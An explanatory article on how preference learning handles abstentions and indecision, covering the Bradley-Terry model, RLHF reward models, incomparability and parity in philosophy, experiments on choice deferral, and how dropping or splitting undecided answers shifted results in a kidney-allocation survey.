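# Learning human preferences from choices that include abstention or indecision

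## How preferences are learned from pairwise choices

Preference learning means inferring what people value from their choices, so that a computer system can act on those values without anyone writing them out as rules. It usually relies on pairwise comparisons, in which a person sees two options and picks one. For example, chatbot developers collect people's picks between two replies to the same message. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) list other uses, including deciding whom a driverless car should spare, how to allocate food to food banks, and which patient should receive a kidney.

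People asked to compare two options do not always have a preference to report. Some skip the question, some answer that they cannot choose, and some would rather flip a coin. The standard methods, which turn choices into numbers, have no natural way to represent these responses.

### From a choice to a score

In a kidney exchange, patients who each have a willing but medically incompatible donor swap donors, and a program works out who swaps with whom. Often several sets of swaps would save the same number of people. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, asked the public how to choose among them. They invented eight patients who differed in age (30 or 70), drinking before diagnosis (one drink a month or five a day) and other health (no major problems, or skin cancer in remission). Each of 289 participants saw all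 28 possible pairs and chose who in each pair should get the only kidney. This was a forced choice, meaning that participants could answer only "first" or "second". The analysis covers 8,092 comparisons (289 × 28), so every participant's record is complete. The healthy 30-year-old light drinker won 94.0 per cent of comparisons and the 70-year-old heavy drinker with past cancer won 6.4 per cent.

To turn such answers into scores, researchers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each option gets a positive strength $p$, and the chance that a person picks A over B is A's share of the two strengths:

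$$P(A \text{ over } B)=\frac{p_A}{p_A+p_B}$$

Writing each strength as $p=e^{u}$, where $u$ is the option's utility, gives the form that most AI work uses:

$$P(A \text{ over } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_A-u_B)}}$$

The predicted chance of picking A depends only on the utility gap $u_A-u_B$, so adding ten to every utility changes no prediction. With a gap of 0, the chance is 50 per cent. With a gap of 1, it is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73 per cent, so roughly one answer in four goes to the option with the lower utility. A gap of 2 gives 88 per cent, and a gap of 3 gives 95 per cent.

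Nobody observes the utilities. The analyst looks for the values that make the recorded answers as probable as possible, which means maximising the likelihood, a product with one factor for each of the $N$ comparisons:

$$L(u)=\prod_{k=1}^{N}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_{c_k}-u_{r_k})}}$$

Here $c_k$ is the option the person chose in comparison $k$, and $r_k$ is the one they rejected. If 73 out of 100 people pick A over B, the likelihood is highest when the model's probability of choosing A over B is 0.73, which corresponds to a gap of $\ln(73/27)\approx 0.99$.

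With three or more options, the fit becomes a compromise because the gaps have to add up. Freedman and colleagues give an example in which patient a beats b in 63 of 100 comparisons, b beats c in 58, and a beats c in 72. The first two results imply gaps of 0.53 and 0.32, which sum to roughly 0.85, but the third implies a gap of 0.94. The best fit gives strengths of 1.00, 0.57 and 0.40 and predicts 64, 59 and 71 wins. These predictions are close to the observed results, but the method doesn't guarantee a close fit.

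*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that economists have long known the same formula as the binary logit model of choice. A chatbot has far too many possible replies to store a score for each, so developers train a reward model, which scores replies to predict which ones people prefer. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the usual construction, in which the developer adds a small output layer to a language model so that it gives a single score for a message and a reply, then trains the whole model to score chosen replies higher than rejected ones. Each comparison contributes the loss $-\log \sigma(r_c-r_r)$, where $r_c$ and $r_r$ are the scores of the chosen and rejected replies and $\sigma$ is the logistic function above. If the model already scores one reply higher by 1, a person who picks that reply adds 0.31 to the loss,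 and a person who picks the other adds 1.31. Choices that contradict the current scores therefore change them most.

The last step is to use the scores to make decisions. In the kidney study, the program first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then chooses the solution of that size with the highest total score. Over twenty simulated five-year runs, about 61.7 per cent of patients found a match with or without the scores, but using the scores meant that the highest-scoring type of patient was matched nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring type. When Freedman and colleagues replaced the fitted scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order, the matches barely changed, so the results depended almost entirely on the order of the scores.

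This matters for close calls. The fitted strengths of the 30-year-old heavy drinker and the 70-year-old light drinker, both otherwise healthy, are 0.103 and 0.070. By the formula, about 60 per cent of people would pick the younger patient, but a program that has to choose between just these two picks the younger one every time. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020), a follow-up to the study, notes that when the choice is between the two healthy 30-year-olds, the light drinker always wins too.

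For chatbots, acting on the scores means further training. The language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards replies that score well. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, state the usual objective as the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the model that training started from:

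$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, KL measures how far apart their outputs are, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It still uses the Bradley-Terry formula. A reply's score is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the model in training to its probability under the starting model, up to a constant that cancels in comparisons. The same logistic curve converts differences in score into probabilities of being chosen.

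As of late 2026, preference training is one part of a longer process. Lambert divides the training that follows a model's initial training on text into instruction tuning, preference tuning, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Preference tuning covers qualities that can't be checked mechanically, such as style and tone. Many teams use comparisons made by other AI models as well as by people, and the mix behind the latest systems is not public. Anthropic describes the post-training of Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, only in general terms, as aiming for behaviour that fits the values in a written constitution. When developers fit a model to choices between two options, the Bradley-Terry formula remains the default.

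### What a single score builds in

Any method that gives each option one number relies on two assumptions. Both are easiest to state using the relation "at least as good as", which covers strict preference and equality.

Completeness is the assumption that, for any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity is the assumption that a person who finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, also finds A at least as good as C.

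Once an analyst gives every option a utility, the resulting ranking is complete and transitive, even if the preferences of the people surveyed are not. It is complete because, of any two real numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. It is transitive because if $u_A\ge u_B$ and $u_B\ge u_C$, then $u_A\ge u_C$. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) explains, numbers can represent a person's preferences exactly, with A given a higher number than B just when the person prefers A to B, only if those preferences are complete and transitive.

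The assumption that preferences are transitive has well-known counterexamples. Someone choosing among three boxes of Christmas ornaments may prefer box 1 to box 2 for its red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball. Raheja and Pochhi report that human preferences do form such cycles when different attributes decide different comparisons. Suppose 70 per cent of people pick A over B, 70 per cent pick B over C, and 70 per cent pick C over A. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three options the same utility, so it predicts an even split for each pair instead of the 70 per cent majorities.

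Indifference can also be intransitive. In a row of a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the one before, nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, but the first and last taste very different. A person can therefore judge every neighbouring pair equal without judging the first and last cups equal.

Completeness gets less attention in machine learning, perhaps because its failures are harder to see. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people often neither have nor need complete preferences, since someone who knows which of five objects she likes best has no reason to rank the other four. It also describes pairs of options that a person might be unable to rank even when asked to, such as the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda.

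### Four relations, two buttons

Without completeness, two options can stand in four relations in a person's mind. They correspond to the four ways of answering two yes-or-no questions.

| Is A at least as good as B? | Is B at least as good as A? | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The person prefers A |
| No | Yes | The person prefers B |
| Yes | Yes | Indifference |
| No | No | Incomparability |

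Completeness rules out the bottom row, incomparability. Both indifference and incomparability leave a person with no preference between two options, but a small improvement to one option can distinguish them. If the plan to destroy the pyramids now spares one minor tomb, a person who found the two losses exactly equal will prefer that plan, while a person who could not rank them probably still can't. The Bradley-Terry formula can express indifference as a score gap of zero, although fitted scores are almost never exactly equal, and a program that picks the higher score will find a winner anyway. The formula cannot express incomparability, because given any two real numbers, one is always at least as large as the other.

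All this concerns a person's mental state, whereas a dataset records answers, which are actions. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preferences by choices, without reference to mental states, and some economists still hold a version of that view. Such a definition rules out incomparability by assumption. The formal theory requires a chooser to take at least one item from every menu, and it counts a chosen item as at least as good as everything else on that menu. Preferences are therefore complete, meaning that any two items can be compared. For the same reason, a forced-choice survey cannot show that people's preferences are complete, because it would record a choice for every pair whether they were or not.

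Flanigan and Si use two examples to support the distinction between being torn and being indifferent. In the first, a runaway trolley can spare your mother or a thousand strangers. In the second, it can spare an old sandwich or a plastic bag. Many people would hesitate over both, in the first case because strong reasons pull in opposite directions and in the second because there is hardly a reason on either side. If people can only answer "first" or "second", both cases are recorded in the same way, as a single choice. Even more information is lost in group data. When a hundred people split evenly between A and B, the fitted gap between the options is zero whether all of them are indifferent and guessing, all are torn and guessing, or half firmly want A and half firmly want B.

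Decisive answers also need careful interpretation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference labels as judgments people make under instructions and time pressure, often about ambiguous material, rather than as ground truth. Lambert shows a comparison that an early version of ChatGPT showed him, in which the two replies had nearly the same content. Choosing between them would have carried the same weight in the data as choosing between a good reply and a dangerous one.

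An undecided answer is any response that names no winner. It differs from indecision, which is the state of not having settled on either option. Someone who has not settled on an option may still click "first", and someone with a firm preference may abstain. The method cannot represent an undecided answer. Each training record consists of a message, a chosen reply and a rejected reply, and the formula gives A and B chances that sum to one, which leaves no probability for a third response. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the absence of ties (labels recording that neither option won) first among the model's limitations. Extensions of the formula allow a third answer, but they are not the default.

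Developers therefore have to decide how to handle undecided answers, and practice varies. The chatbot comparison site Arena has offered users a "tie" button. Many labelling tasks use a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. Some early work on chatbots instead used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint, and kept only the side of the scale that the person had picked. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes projects that leave out comparisons marked "incomparable", and one that did not allow "equally preferred" as an answer on the grounds that such cases are too rare to matter much. It also describes interfaces that let people avoid a hard choice by indicating that two options are incomparable, that they are unsure, or that the options seem similar. Developers commonly interpret that response as "equally preferable" and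 record each option as having an even chance of being preferred.

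## What an undecided answer can mean

People may give an undecided answer because they find the two options about equally good, want neither, want more information, or have a preference but would rather not be the one to act on it. Recording the answer as an even chance of choosing each option suits the first case but may not suit the others.

### Seven reasons for not choosing

The simplest reason for an undecided answer is that the options are nearly equal. Two chatbot replies may differ by only a word, so the choice between them doesn't matter. Dhar (1997) found that consumers were more likely to put off choosing when the options were close in attractiveness. The effect weakened when subjects first practised making monetary trade-offs among the options, which suggests that they hesitated partly because they hadn't worked out what the differences were worth.

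A person may abstain because both options are bad. Someone comparing two rude replies may want neither, yet be clear about which is ruder. *Decide To Defer* (Su, 2023) found that people deferred more when the options were similar and when they were low in value, and that low average value was the stronger predictor. This kind of abstention is compatible with complete preferences, because the person can rank "neither" as a third option above the other two.

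People may also be undecided because both options are good. The economist Thomas Schelling once went to a bookshop to buy an encyclopedia for his children, found two attractive ones, and left with neither, though he would happily have bought either if it had been the only one there (Shafir, Simonson and Tversky, 1993, *Reason-based choice*). McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, cite evidence that people avoid choosing between two highly valued options to manage the unpleasant feelings the choice brings.

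Conflict arises when each option is better in some respect. One flat costs $290 a month and is 25 minutes from campus, while another costs $350 and is 7 minutes away. A student who cares about both money and time has a reason to choose each. A more serious case is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying with his elderly mother. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that the student could know exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how much his mother would suffer, and still be torn.

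In other cases, more information would help. A respondent comparing two medical answers may not know which is correct. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, use the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between "tentative" incompleteness, which comes from limited information, and "assertive" incompleteness, which comes from an unresolved conflict of values. People may also wait for information that would not change their choice. In an experiment that Shafir and colleagues describe, students imagined that they had just taken a hard exam and could buy a cheap holiday in Hawaii. Of those who knew they had passed, 54 per cent would buy it, as would 57 per cent of those who knew they had failed. Of those who did not yet know the result, only 32 per cent would buy it, and 61 per cent would pay $5 to keep the offer open until they knew.

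Some people abstain because they do not want responsibility for the decision. A respondent may believe that the younger of two patients should get a kidney but decline to say so because she doesn't want to decide who lives. McElfresh and colleagues cite research in moral psychology in which people did not want to "play god" and preferred to leave the decision to someone or something else. High stakes alone can also lead people to defer. *Decision importance as a cue for deferral* reports seven experiments in which people put off important decisions more often than unimportant ones, even when waiting cost money and brought no material benefit. The effect did not depend on conflict between the options, though it disappeared when one option was clearly better.

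Finally, a respondent may want a fair lottery. She may think a coin flip treats two patients fairly because it gives them the same chance, even if she thinks one has a slightly stronger claim. Philosophers usually discuss coin flips for dilemmas with the same reasons on both sides, as in *Sophie's Choice*, where a concentration camp guard orders a mother to choose which of her two children he will kill. In the kidney surveys of McElfresh and colleagues, people also asked for a coin flip when the patients' claims were unequal. Some people want chance to decide even when only their own money is at stake, so fairness to others isn't the only motive. Costa-Gomes and colleagues report that when Agranov and Ortoleva (2017) gave people the same decision several times, many were willing to pay a small amount to have it made at random.

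### The small-improvement test

Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, describes the usual test for telling indifference from incomparability, which the philosopher Ronald de Sousa introduced in 1974. In her example, someone compares a career as a corporate lawyer with a career as a philosopher and finds neither better. If the lawyer's salary rises by $1,000, she prefers the better-paid legal career to the original one, but still finds it neither better nor worse than philosophy. An indifferent person would now prefer the legal career, as in the example of the pyramids, so she was not indifferent.

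Call the original legal career A, the philosophical career B, and the better-paid legal career A+. An analyst who reads her first answer as indifference writes

$$u_A=u_B$$

She prefers A+ to A, so $u_{A+}>u_A$. Combined with $u_A=u_B$, this gives $u_{A+}>u_B$, which means that she prefers A+ to B, but she has just said that she doesn't. Her three answers are consistent with one another, and the contradiction comes only from treating her indecision between A and B as equal utility.

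Fitting a Bradley-Terry model hides the contradiction by spreading it across the scores. Suppose that 95 of 100 people choose A+ over A, but all 100 are undecided between A and B and between A+ and B. If the analyst records each undecided pair as an even split, no set of scores reproduces all three results. The best fit predicts that 79 people in 100 choose A+ over A, 66 choose A+ over B, and 66 choose B over A. It therefore underestimates the preference for A+ over A and adds preferences for A+ over B and for B over A, although everyone was undecided on both pairs.

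In this test, near-equality can look like incomparability when a person cannot detect small differences. Suppose she notices only utility gaps larger than 1, and that A, B and A+ are worth 0, 0.6 and 1.2 to her. She prefers A+ to A but cannot separate B from either of them. Improving A by more than twice her threshold would reveal the near-equality, because she would then prefer the improved A to B. The test is also less informative about people who object to choosing at all. A respondent who refuses to play god, or who wants a lottery, will probably refuse again after a small improvement to one patient's prospects, even if she has a firm view about which patient has the stronger claim.

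### Completeness as a rule of reason

The standard theory of choice under risk, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s, assumes completeness, meaning that a person always prefers one of two options or is indifferent between them. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, called this "perhaps the most questionable" of the theory's axioms. All of the axioms describe real people inaccurately, but Aumann also found this one hard to accept as a standard of rationality. Some choices are hypothetical ones that a person will never face, and others are too complex for intuition to settle. For example, someone may prefer a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75 per cent chance of coffee and a 25 per cent chance of tea, but prefer the lottery if the chances are reversed, and still be unwilling to name the exact odds at which she would switch. Aumann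 doubted that rationality requires her to name them.

Much of utility theory still holds without completeness, but utilities carry less information about preferences. In Aumann's version, if a person prefers X to Y, X gets the higher utility, but a higher utility no longer implies a preference. More than one utility function can therefore represent the same person's preferences, even after allowing for changes of scale, and some later models use several at once.

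Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, showed that an observer who sees enough of a person's choices can tell indifference from indecisiveness. This answers a sceptic who holds, with Samuelson, that choices reveal only complete preferences. Suppose a person offered only A and B sometimes takes A and sometimes B, so both count as acceptable. When A+, which is better than A, is added to the menu, she stops taking A but still sometimes takes B. If she were indifferent between A and B, she would have stopped taking B as well. Her choices violate the usual consistency rule, the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under that rule, if A is acceptable when B is available, then whenever both are on a menu and B is acceptable, A must be acceptable too. Eliaz and Ok weaken the rule so that her pattern of choices counts as coherent, and they treat it as a mark of indecisiveness.

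Danan (2005), in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, points out that choices reveal preferences straightforwardly only if the preferences are complete. Eliaz and Ok's method needs several observations of the same person, so a preference dataset with one answer per person for each pair cannot show the pattern they describe.

### Parity, vagueness and ignorance

Philosophers disagree about what it means when an option fails the small-improvement test. Most accounts assume that if two things are comparable, one is better or they are equally good. Chang rejects that assumption and proposes a fourth relation, parity, in which two options are comparable but neither is better and they are not equally good.

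Chang's argument uses a chain of sculptors. Suppose that Mozart and Michelangelo fail the test, so that neither is more creative and they are not equally creative. The next sculptor in the chain is slightly worse than Michelangelo in one respect, and each one after that is slightly worse than the last, ending with a hopeless sculptor whom Chang names Talentlessi. Mozart is clearly comparable with Talentlessi, since Mozart is far more creative. Chang holds that one small change in a single respect cannot turn two comparable things into incomparable ones. It follows that Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the chain, including Michelangelo. She limits the argument to cases where people can weigh one respect against another. It fails, for example, under a rule that one state of affairs is better only when somebody gains and nobody loses. Under that rule, well-being levels of 10 and 9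 for two people are incomparable with levels of 9 and 10, but raising the 9 to 10 in the second case makes it better than the first.

The chain resembles the puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into a non-heap, although removing enough grains does. This resemblance supports John Broome's rival view that hard comparisons are cases of vagueness. On this view, it may be neither true nor false that Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo, just as a man with thinning hair may be neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald. Chang foresaw the objection and suggested that comparability, unlike baldness, doesn't seem to come in degrees, though she admitted that this may not be decisive. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, later argued that Chang's chain does depend on vagueness in the word "comparable". In *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, Chang appeals instead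 to how people resolve such cases. Stipulating that the man counts as bald leaves nothing to find out, but someone who stipulates that the legal career counts as better still has to work out which career to take.

A third view is that one option is better, or the two are equal, and the person doesn't know which. The small-improvement test cannot refute this. If law might be better or worse than philosophy by the equivalent of $20,000 a year, a raise of $1,000 will not make anyone sure. Chang's best reply is that a person can taste a cup of coffee and a cup of tea, find neither better, and find that a slightly more fragrant cup of the tea is better than the first cup of tea but still no better than the coffee. The person is the authority on what tastes better to them, so it is hard to see what fact they could be missing. The reply is weaker for careers or public policies, where people can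 be wrong about which option is better. For those cases, Chang argues that a committee that has read and discussed everything two philosophers have written may have positive evidence that neither is more talented. She adds that anyone who calls such judgments mistaken has to explain why they are so common. Wang describes the ignorance view as a minority position among philosophers who work on hard choices.

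For preference data, the dispute matters mostly for deciding what to do after an undecided answer. If the person doesn't know how the options compare, more time or information could reveal an existing preference or equality. If the options are on a par, or "better" is vague, there may be no existing preference or equality to find, and a later answer may express a preference the person has formed since.

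### Evidence from experiments

Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir (1992) ran the best-known experiments on undecided answers, which Shafir and colleagues summarise. In one, subjects could choose between two gambles or pay $1 to add a third from a list they had already seen. Some subjects faced a conflict between a 65 per cent chance of $15 and a 30 per cent chance of $35. For others, the second gamble was a 65 per cent chance of $14, so the first was plainly better. Averaged over this experiment and a parallel version with student flats, subjects asked for another option 64 per cent of the time under conflict and 40 per cent when one option was plainly better. That better option was also available to the subjects who faced a conflict, so people who simply maximise value should not have asked for another option more often under conflict.

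In another experiment, students considered imaginary bargains on CD players. When one good player was on sale, 34 per cent said they would wait and learn more. This rose to 46 per cent when a second good player was also on sale, but was 24 per cent when the second player was inferior. Students might have taken two bargains in one shop as a sign of more bargains elsewhere, so Tversky and Shafir also ran a version with real prizes and no option to wait. Three quarters of the students gave up $1.50 for a metal pen when it was the only prize, but only 47 per cent gave up the money when they could choose between the metal pen and a pair of plastic pens.

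These results have not held up well. *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral* (2022) reports 40 direct and conceptual replications, with 26,703 participants in total, that cast doubt on the link between conflict and deferral. The replications test whether people defer more when two options compete than when there is only one option or when one of the two is plainly better. People may still feel torn when options conflict, but the original results are poor evidence that conflict makes them defer. Even if those results had held up, they would not show that preferences are incomplete, because a person can find a choice difficult and still have a preference.

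Economists have tried to test completeness more directly by seeing whether people will give up money to postpone a choice. In *Are preferences complete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) let subjects commit to either a lottery or a sum of cash and get a small bonus, or give up the bonus and choose a week later. This is the small-improvement test with real money, since an indifferent person would commit and take the bonus. Danan and Ziegelmeyer concluded that preferences were "significantly incomplete". The design rules out indifference, but it cannot distinguish incomparability from a wish for flexibility. Someone with complete preferences who expects to learn something or change her mind during the week also has a reason to wait.

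In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), Cettolin and Riedl asked subjects to choose between a bet with known odds and a bet with unknown odds, or to let a random device choose. The known odds improved from one question to the next, so a person who used the device only when indifferent should have used it only once. Half of the subjects used it more than once, which Cettolin and Riedl show to be incompatible with models of complete preferences for this series of questions. In a follow-up, about a third of the repeat users were always willing to pay a small amount for the device, and half never were. Willingness to pay suggests that a person wants chance to decide. The people who never paid fit a model in which a person holds a range of estimates of the odds and prefers a bet only if it is better under all of them. The experiment thus separates a wish for chance to decide from incomplete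 preferences, which look the same in a single answer. Because it concerns uncertainty about odds, it is weaker evidence about people whose values conflict.

Costa-Gomes and colleagues showed subjects all 26 possible menus of two to five headsets from a set of five. The headsets had similar prices but different strengths. One group had to pick a headset from every menu, while the other could answer "I'm not choosing now". At the end, each subject made a final choice from one randomly selected menu, and a quarter of them won the headset they chose. It cost these winners £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second if they had deferred on that menu, and £4 or £6 if they switched from an earlier pick.

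About 35 per cent of those who could defer did so at least once, and they deferred at about 12 menus on average. Across both experiments, 71 per cent of the group that could defer made choices with no reversals or cycles, against 57 per cent of the group that had to choose. But people who defer make fewer choices, so they have fewer chances to contradict themselves. When Costa-Gomes and colleagues subtract the share of random choosers who would also show no reversals or cycles, the gap shrinks from 14 percentage points to about 4.

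A personality questionnaire gives better evidence that forced choice distorts some answers. In the group that had to choose, 70 per cent of the most decisive third of subjects were consistent, compared with 47 per cent of the most indecisive third. In the group that could defer, the figures were 72 and 78 per cent. People probably didn't defer mainly because they lacked information. They deferred about as often in the second experiment, where they learned nothing new before the final choice, as in the first, where they could try the headsets on. Nor did they always defer because they found it hard to compare options. In the first experiment, 58 people deferred on at least one menu that contained a single headset, and the main analysis leaves them out. Costa-Gomes and colleagues accept that deferral alone cannot identify incomplete preferences.

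Other designs are meant to measure how wide the undecided range is. Cubitt, Navarro-Martinez and Starmer (2015) gave people a lottery and a rising series of cash sums, and asked at each step whether they were sure which they preferred. Payment depended only on people's best estimate of where their preference switched from the lottery to the cash, so they had no financial reason to report the unsure range truthfully. Feldman and Zhou (2022), in *An Experimental Test of Indecisiveness in Choice*, registered a design that lets people defer some choices in such lists and treats the deferred range as a range of utilities.

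Indifference is common too. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) let 138 subjects choose more than one item from each of 50 menus of consumer goods. Most came close to maximising a utility function, and most were indifferent between at least one pair of goods, typically more than three. A later version of the design adds a group that can also avoid or delay choosing at a small expected cost, so it can record "both are fine" and "I can't choose" as different actions. A single "tie" button would combine them.

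People who call two options equal do not choose between them at random. Shafir and colleagues describe a study in which Paul Slovic (1975) asked subjects to fill in a missing value so that two gift packages, each containing cash and coupons, would be equally attractive. A week later, when the subjects had to choose between the two packages, 88 per cent chose the one with more of whichever they considered more important, cash or coupons.

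## Dropping, splitting or forcing undecided answers

Developers usually handle undecided answers by deleting the comparison, counting it as half a choice for each option, or requiring people to choose. All three give the Bradley-Terry model data it can use, but they can lead to different conclusions about what people prefer.

### Who uses which treatment

An influential early system, described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), split some undecided answers and dropped others. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. They could pick the better clip, press "tie" if the clips looked about the same, or press "can't tell" if they didn't understand a clip or found it hard to judge. The system counted a tie as half a choice for each clip and dropped pairs marked "can't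 tell".

These two treatments affect training differently. If the model gives the first clip a chance $P$ of winning, a tie contributes this loss:

$$-\tfrac12\log P-\tfrac12\log(1-P)$$

The loss is lowest at $P=0.5$, so each tie pulls the two scores together. If the tied pair is deleted, only the other comparisons determine the two scores.

Deletion made sense for many of these clips. In a task where the robot had to balance a pendulum, the instructions told contractors to expect many ties when the pendulum had fallen and many "can't tell" answers when it was off the screen, because they then lacked the information to judge. But "can't tell" also covered clips that a contractor had seen clearly and still found hard to judge. For the Atari games, the instructions asked people to minimise this answer "unless you truly are confused", which pushed them towards choosing.

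Later robotics papers handle indecision differently. *Human-guided Robot Behavior Learning* (2020) follows the same rule as Christiano and colleagues, while in *Promptable Behaviors* (2023) the user must always choose one of two recorded robot movements. Chatbot developers have used all three treatments. According to Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), developers also filter out items on which annotators disagree a lot, or give them less weight.

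Polis, an online platform for public consultation, uses a fourth treatment. Participants vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements that other participants have written. As Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) explain in *Polis*, the program first maps participants' opinions, recording agreement as +1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. It then divides participants into groups with similar opinions and estimates the chance that a member of each group agrees with a statement:

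$$P(\text{agree})=\frac{1+\text{number who agree}}{2+\text{number who vote}}$$

A statement's consensus score is the product of the groups' estimates. Passes count as votes but not as agreement, so a pass lowers the score exactly as much as a disagreement does. *Group Informed Consensus*, a page from the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind Polis, describes the same calculation. The calculation's stated purpose is to stop large groups from overriding small ones.

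Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, used this rule to help choose principles for training a chatbot. In 2023, they used Polis to ask about 1,000 US adults how a chatbot should behave. Participants cast 38,252 votes, and the third button was labelled "Pass / Unsure". *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the team took statements in order of consensus score, highest first, until it had 95 distinct ideas, which put the cut-off at 0.723.

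A statement's score was the product of two estimates, one for each opinion group. Suppose 84 per cent of each group agreed with a statement and the rest passed. Ignoring the small constants in the formula, it would score 0.84 × 0.84, or about 0.71. It would miss the cut-off even though nobody opposed it. A statement that 86 per cent of each group supported and 14 per cent opposed would score about 0.74 and meet the cut-off. If the team had dropped the passes, the first statement would have scored 1.

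Counting passes this way is defensible if a principle needs active support rather than just a lack of opposition, but harder to defend when people pass because a statement is unclear. Huang and colleagues describe passes as showing "neutrality or indecision" when they measure how divided participants were. Adjusting for passes lowered the median of that measure only from 0.25 to 0.23, which suggests that passes were fairly rare and had little effect on the final list.

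### How the treatment can change the winner

McElfresh and colleagues give an example of a vote between X and Y. When everyone has to choose, X wins by 10 votes to 6. When voters may also answer "undecided", X gets 4 votes, Y gets 5, and 7 people are undecided. Y wins if the undecided answers are dropped. Y also wins, by 8.5 votes to 7.5, if each undecided answer counts as half a vote for each side.

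If the same 16 people voted both times and nobody switched sides, six of the seven undecided voters chose X when they had to choose. Neither treatment takes this into account. To see when each treatment matches a forced vote, let $d$ be the share of people who give a decided answer, $s$ the share of those people who choose X, and $\ell$ the share of undecided people who would choose X if they had to. A forced vote would give X a share of

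$$ds+(1-d)\ell$$

Dropping undecided answers gives X a share of $s$, which is the same only if $\ell=s$, that is, if undecided people lean as decided people vote. Splitting them gives $ds+(1-d)/2$, which is the same only if $\ell=0.5$, that is, if undecided people would divide evenly. When $\ell$ lies between 0.5 and $s$, dropping makes the result look too one-sided and splitting makes it look too close. In the example, $s$ is 4/9 but $\ell$ is 6/7, so both treatments underestimate support for X.

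### An experiment with kidney patients

McElfresh and colleagues tested both treatments in an online survey. They wrote 15 questions, each asking which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking and number of dependent children. One group of 62 people could choose a patient or answer "flip a coin", and a second group of 60 had to choose a patient. The first group chose the coin flip in 275 of their 930 answers, or about 30 per cent.

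On every question, both groups gave more votes to the same patient. The table adds up the votes for these majority patients across the 15 questions. The last column gives the utility gap that each total implies under a Bradley-Terry model.

| Treatment | Majority patient | Other patient | Majority share | Utility gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Forced choice | 751 | 149 | 83% | 1.62 |
| Coin flips dropped | 581 | 74 | 89% | 2.06 |
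| Coin flips split | 718.5 | 211.5 | 77% | 1.22 |

McElfresh and colleagues found that both alternatives differed from forced choice by more than chance would explain (p < 0.01 for each). Dropping the coin flips raised the majority share by about 5 percentage points, and splitting them lowered it by about 6. If the two groups would have voted alike when forced, the people who asked for a coin flip would have chosen the majority patient about 71 per cent of the time, which means they leaned the same way as everyone else but less strongly.

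Unlike in the voting example, no winner changed on these questions. But the size of the gap matters for a system that weighs one consideration against another, and dropping the coin flips gives a gap two thirds larger than splitting them does.

Combining the questions could have produced this result. If people had mostly asked for coin flips on close questions, dropping those answers would have made one-sided questions a larger share of the remaining data. The majority share would then have risen even if decided and undecided people leaned the same way on each question.

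The counts in the paper's appendix rule this out. The two questions with the most coin flips, 35 and 29, were among the more one-sided when people had to choose, with votes of 54 to 6 and 55 to 5. Two of the closest questions drew only nine coin flips each. Weighting the forced answers to match the mix of questions in the decided answers leaves the majority share at 83 per cent. Dropping undecided answers gives a higher majority share than forced choice on 13 of the 15 questions, and splitting them gives a lower share on 11.

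The same counts show that the implied lean towards the majority patient varies widely around the 71 per cent average. It is about 97 per cent on the question with 35 coin flips and about 32 per cent on the closest question, where the undecided people seem to have leaned towards the other patient. These estimates are rough, with about 60 people in each group, but they suggest that no single correction would suit every question.

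A more serious weakness is that the chi-squared test McElfresh and colleagues used treats every answer as if it came from a different person, although each person answered 15 questions. The appendix reports no correction for this. Someone who always favours younger patients contributes 15 related answers, so the data contain less independent information than the test assumes. By a rough calculation, a correlation of 0.1 to 0.15 between one person's answers would make both results non-significant at the usual 5 per cent level, so their statistical strength is uncertain, though their direction is plausible. The appendix also gives the group sizes as 60 and 59, although the vote totals match the 62 and 60 in the main text.

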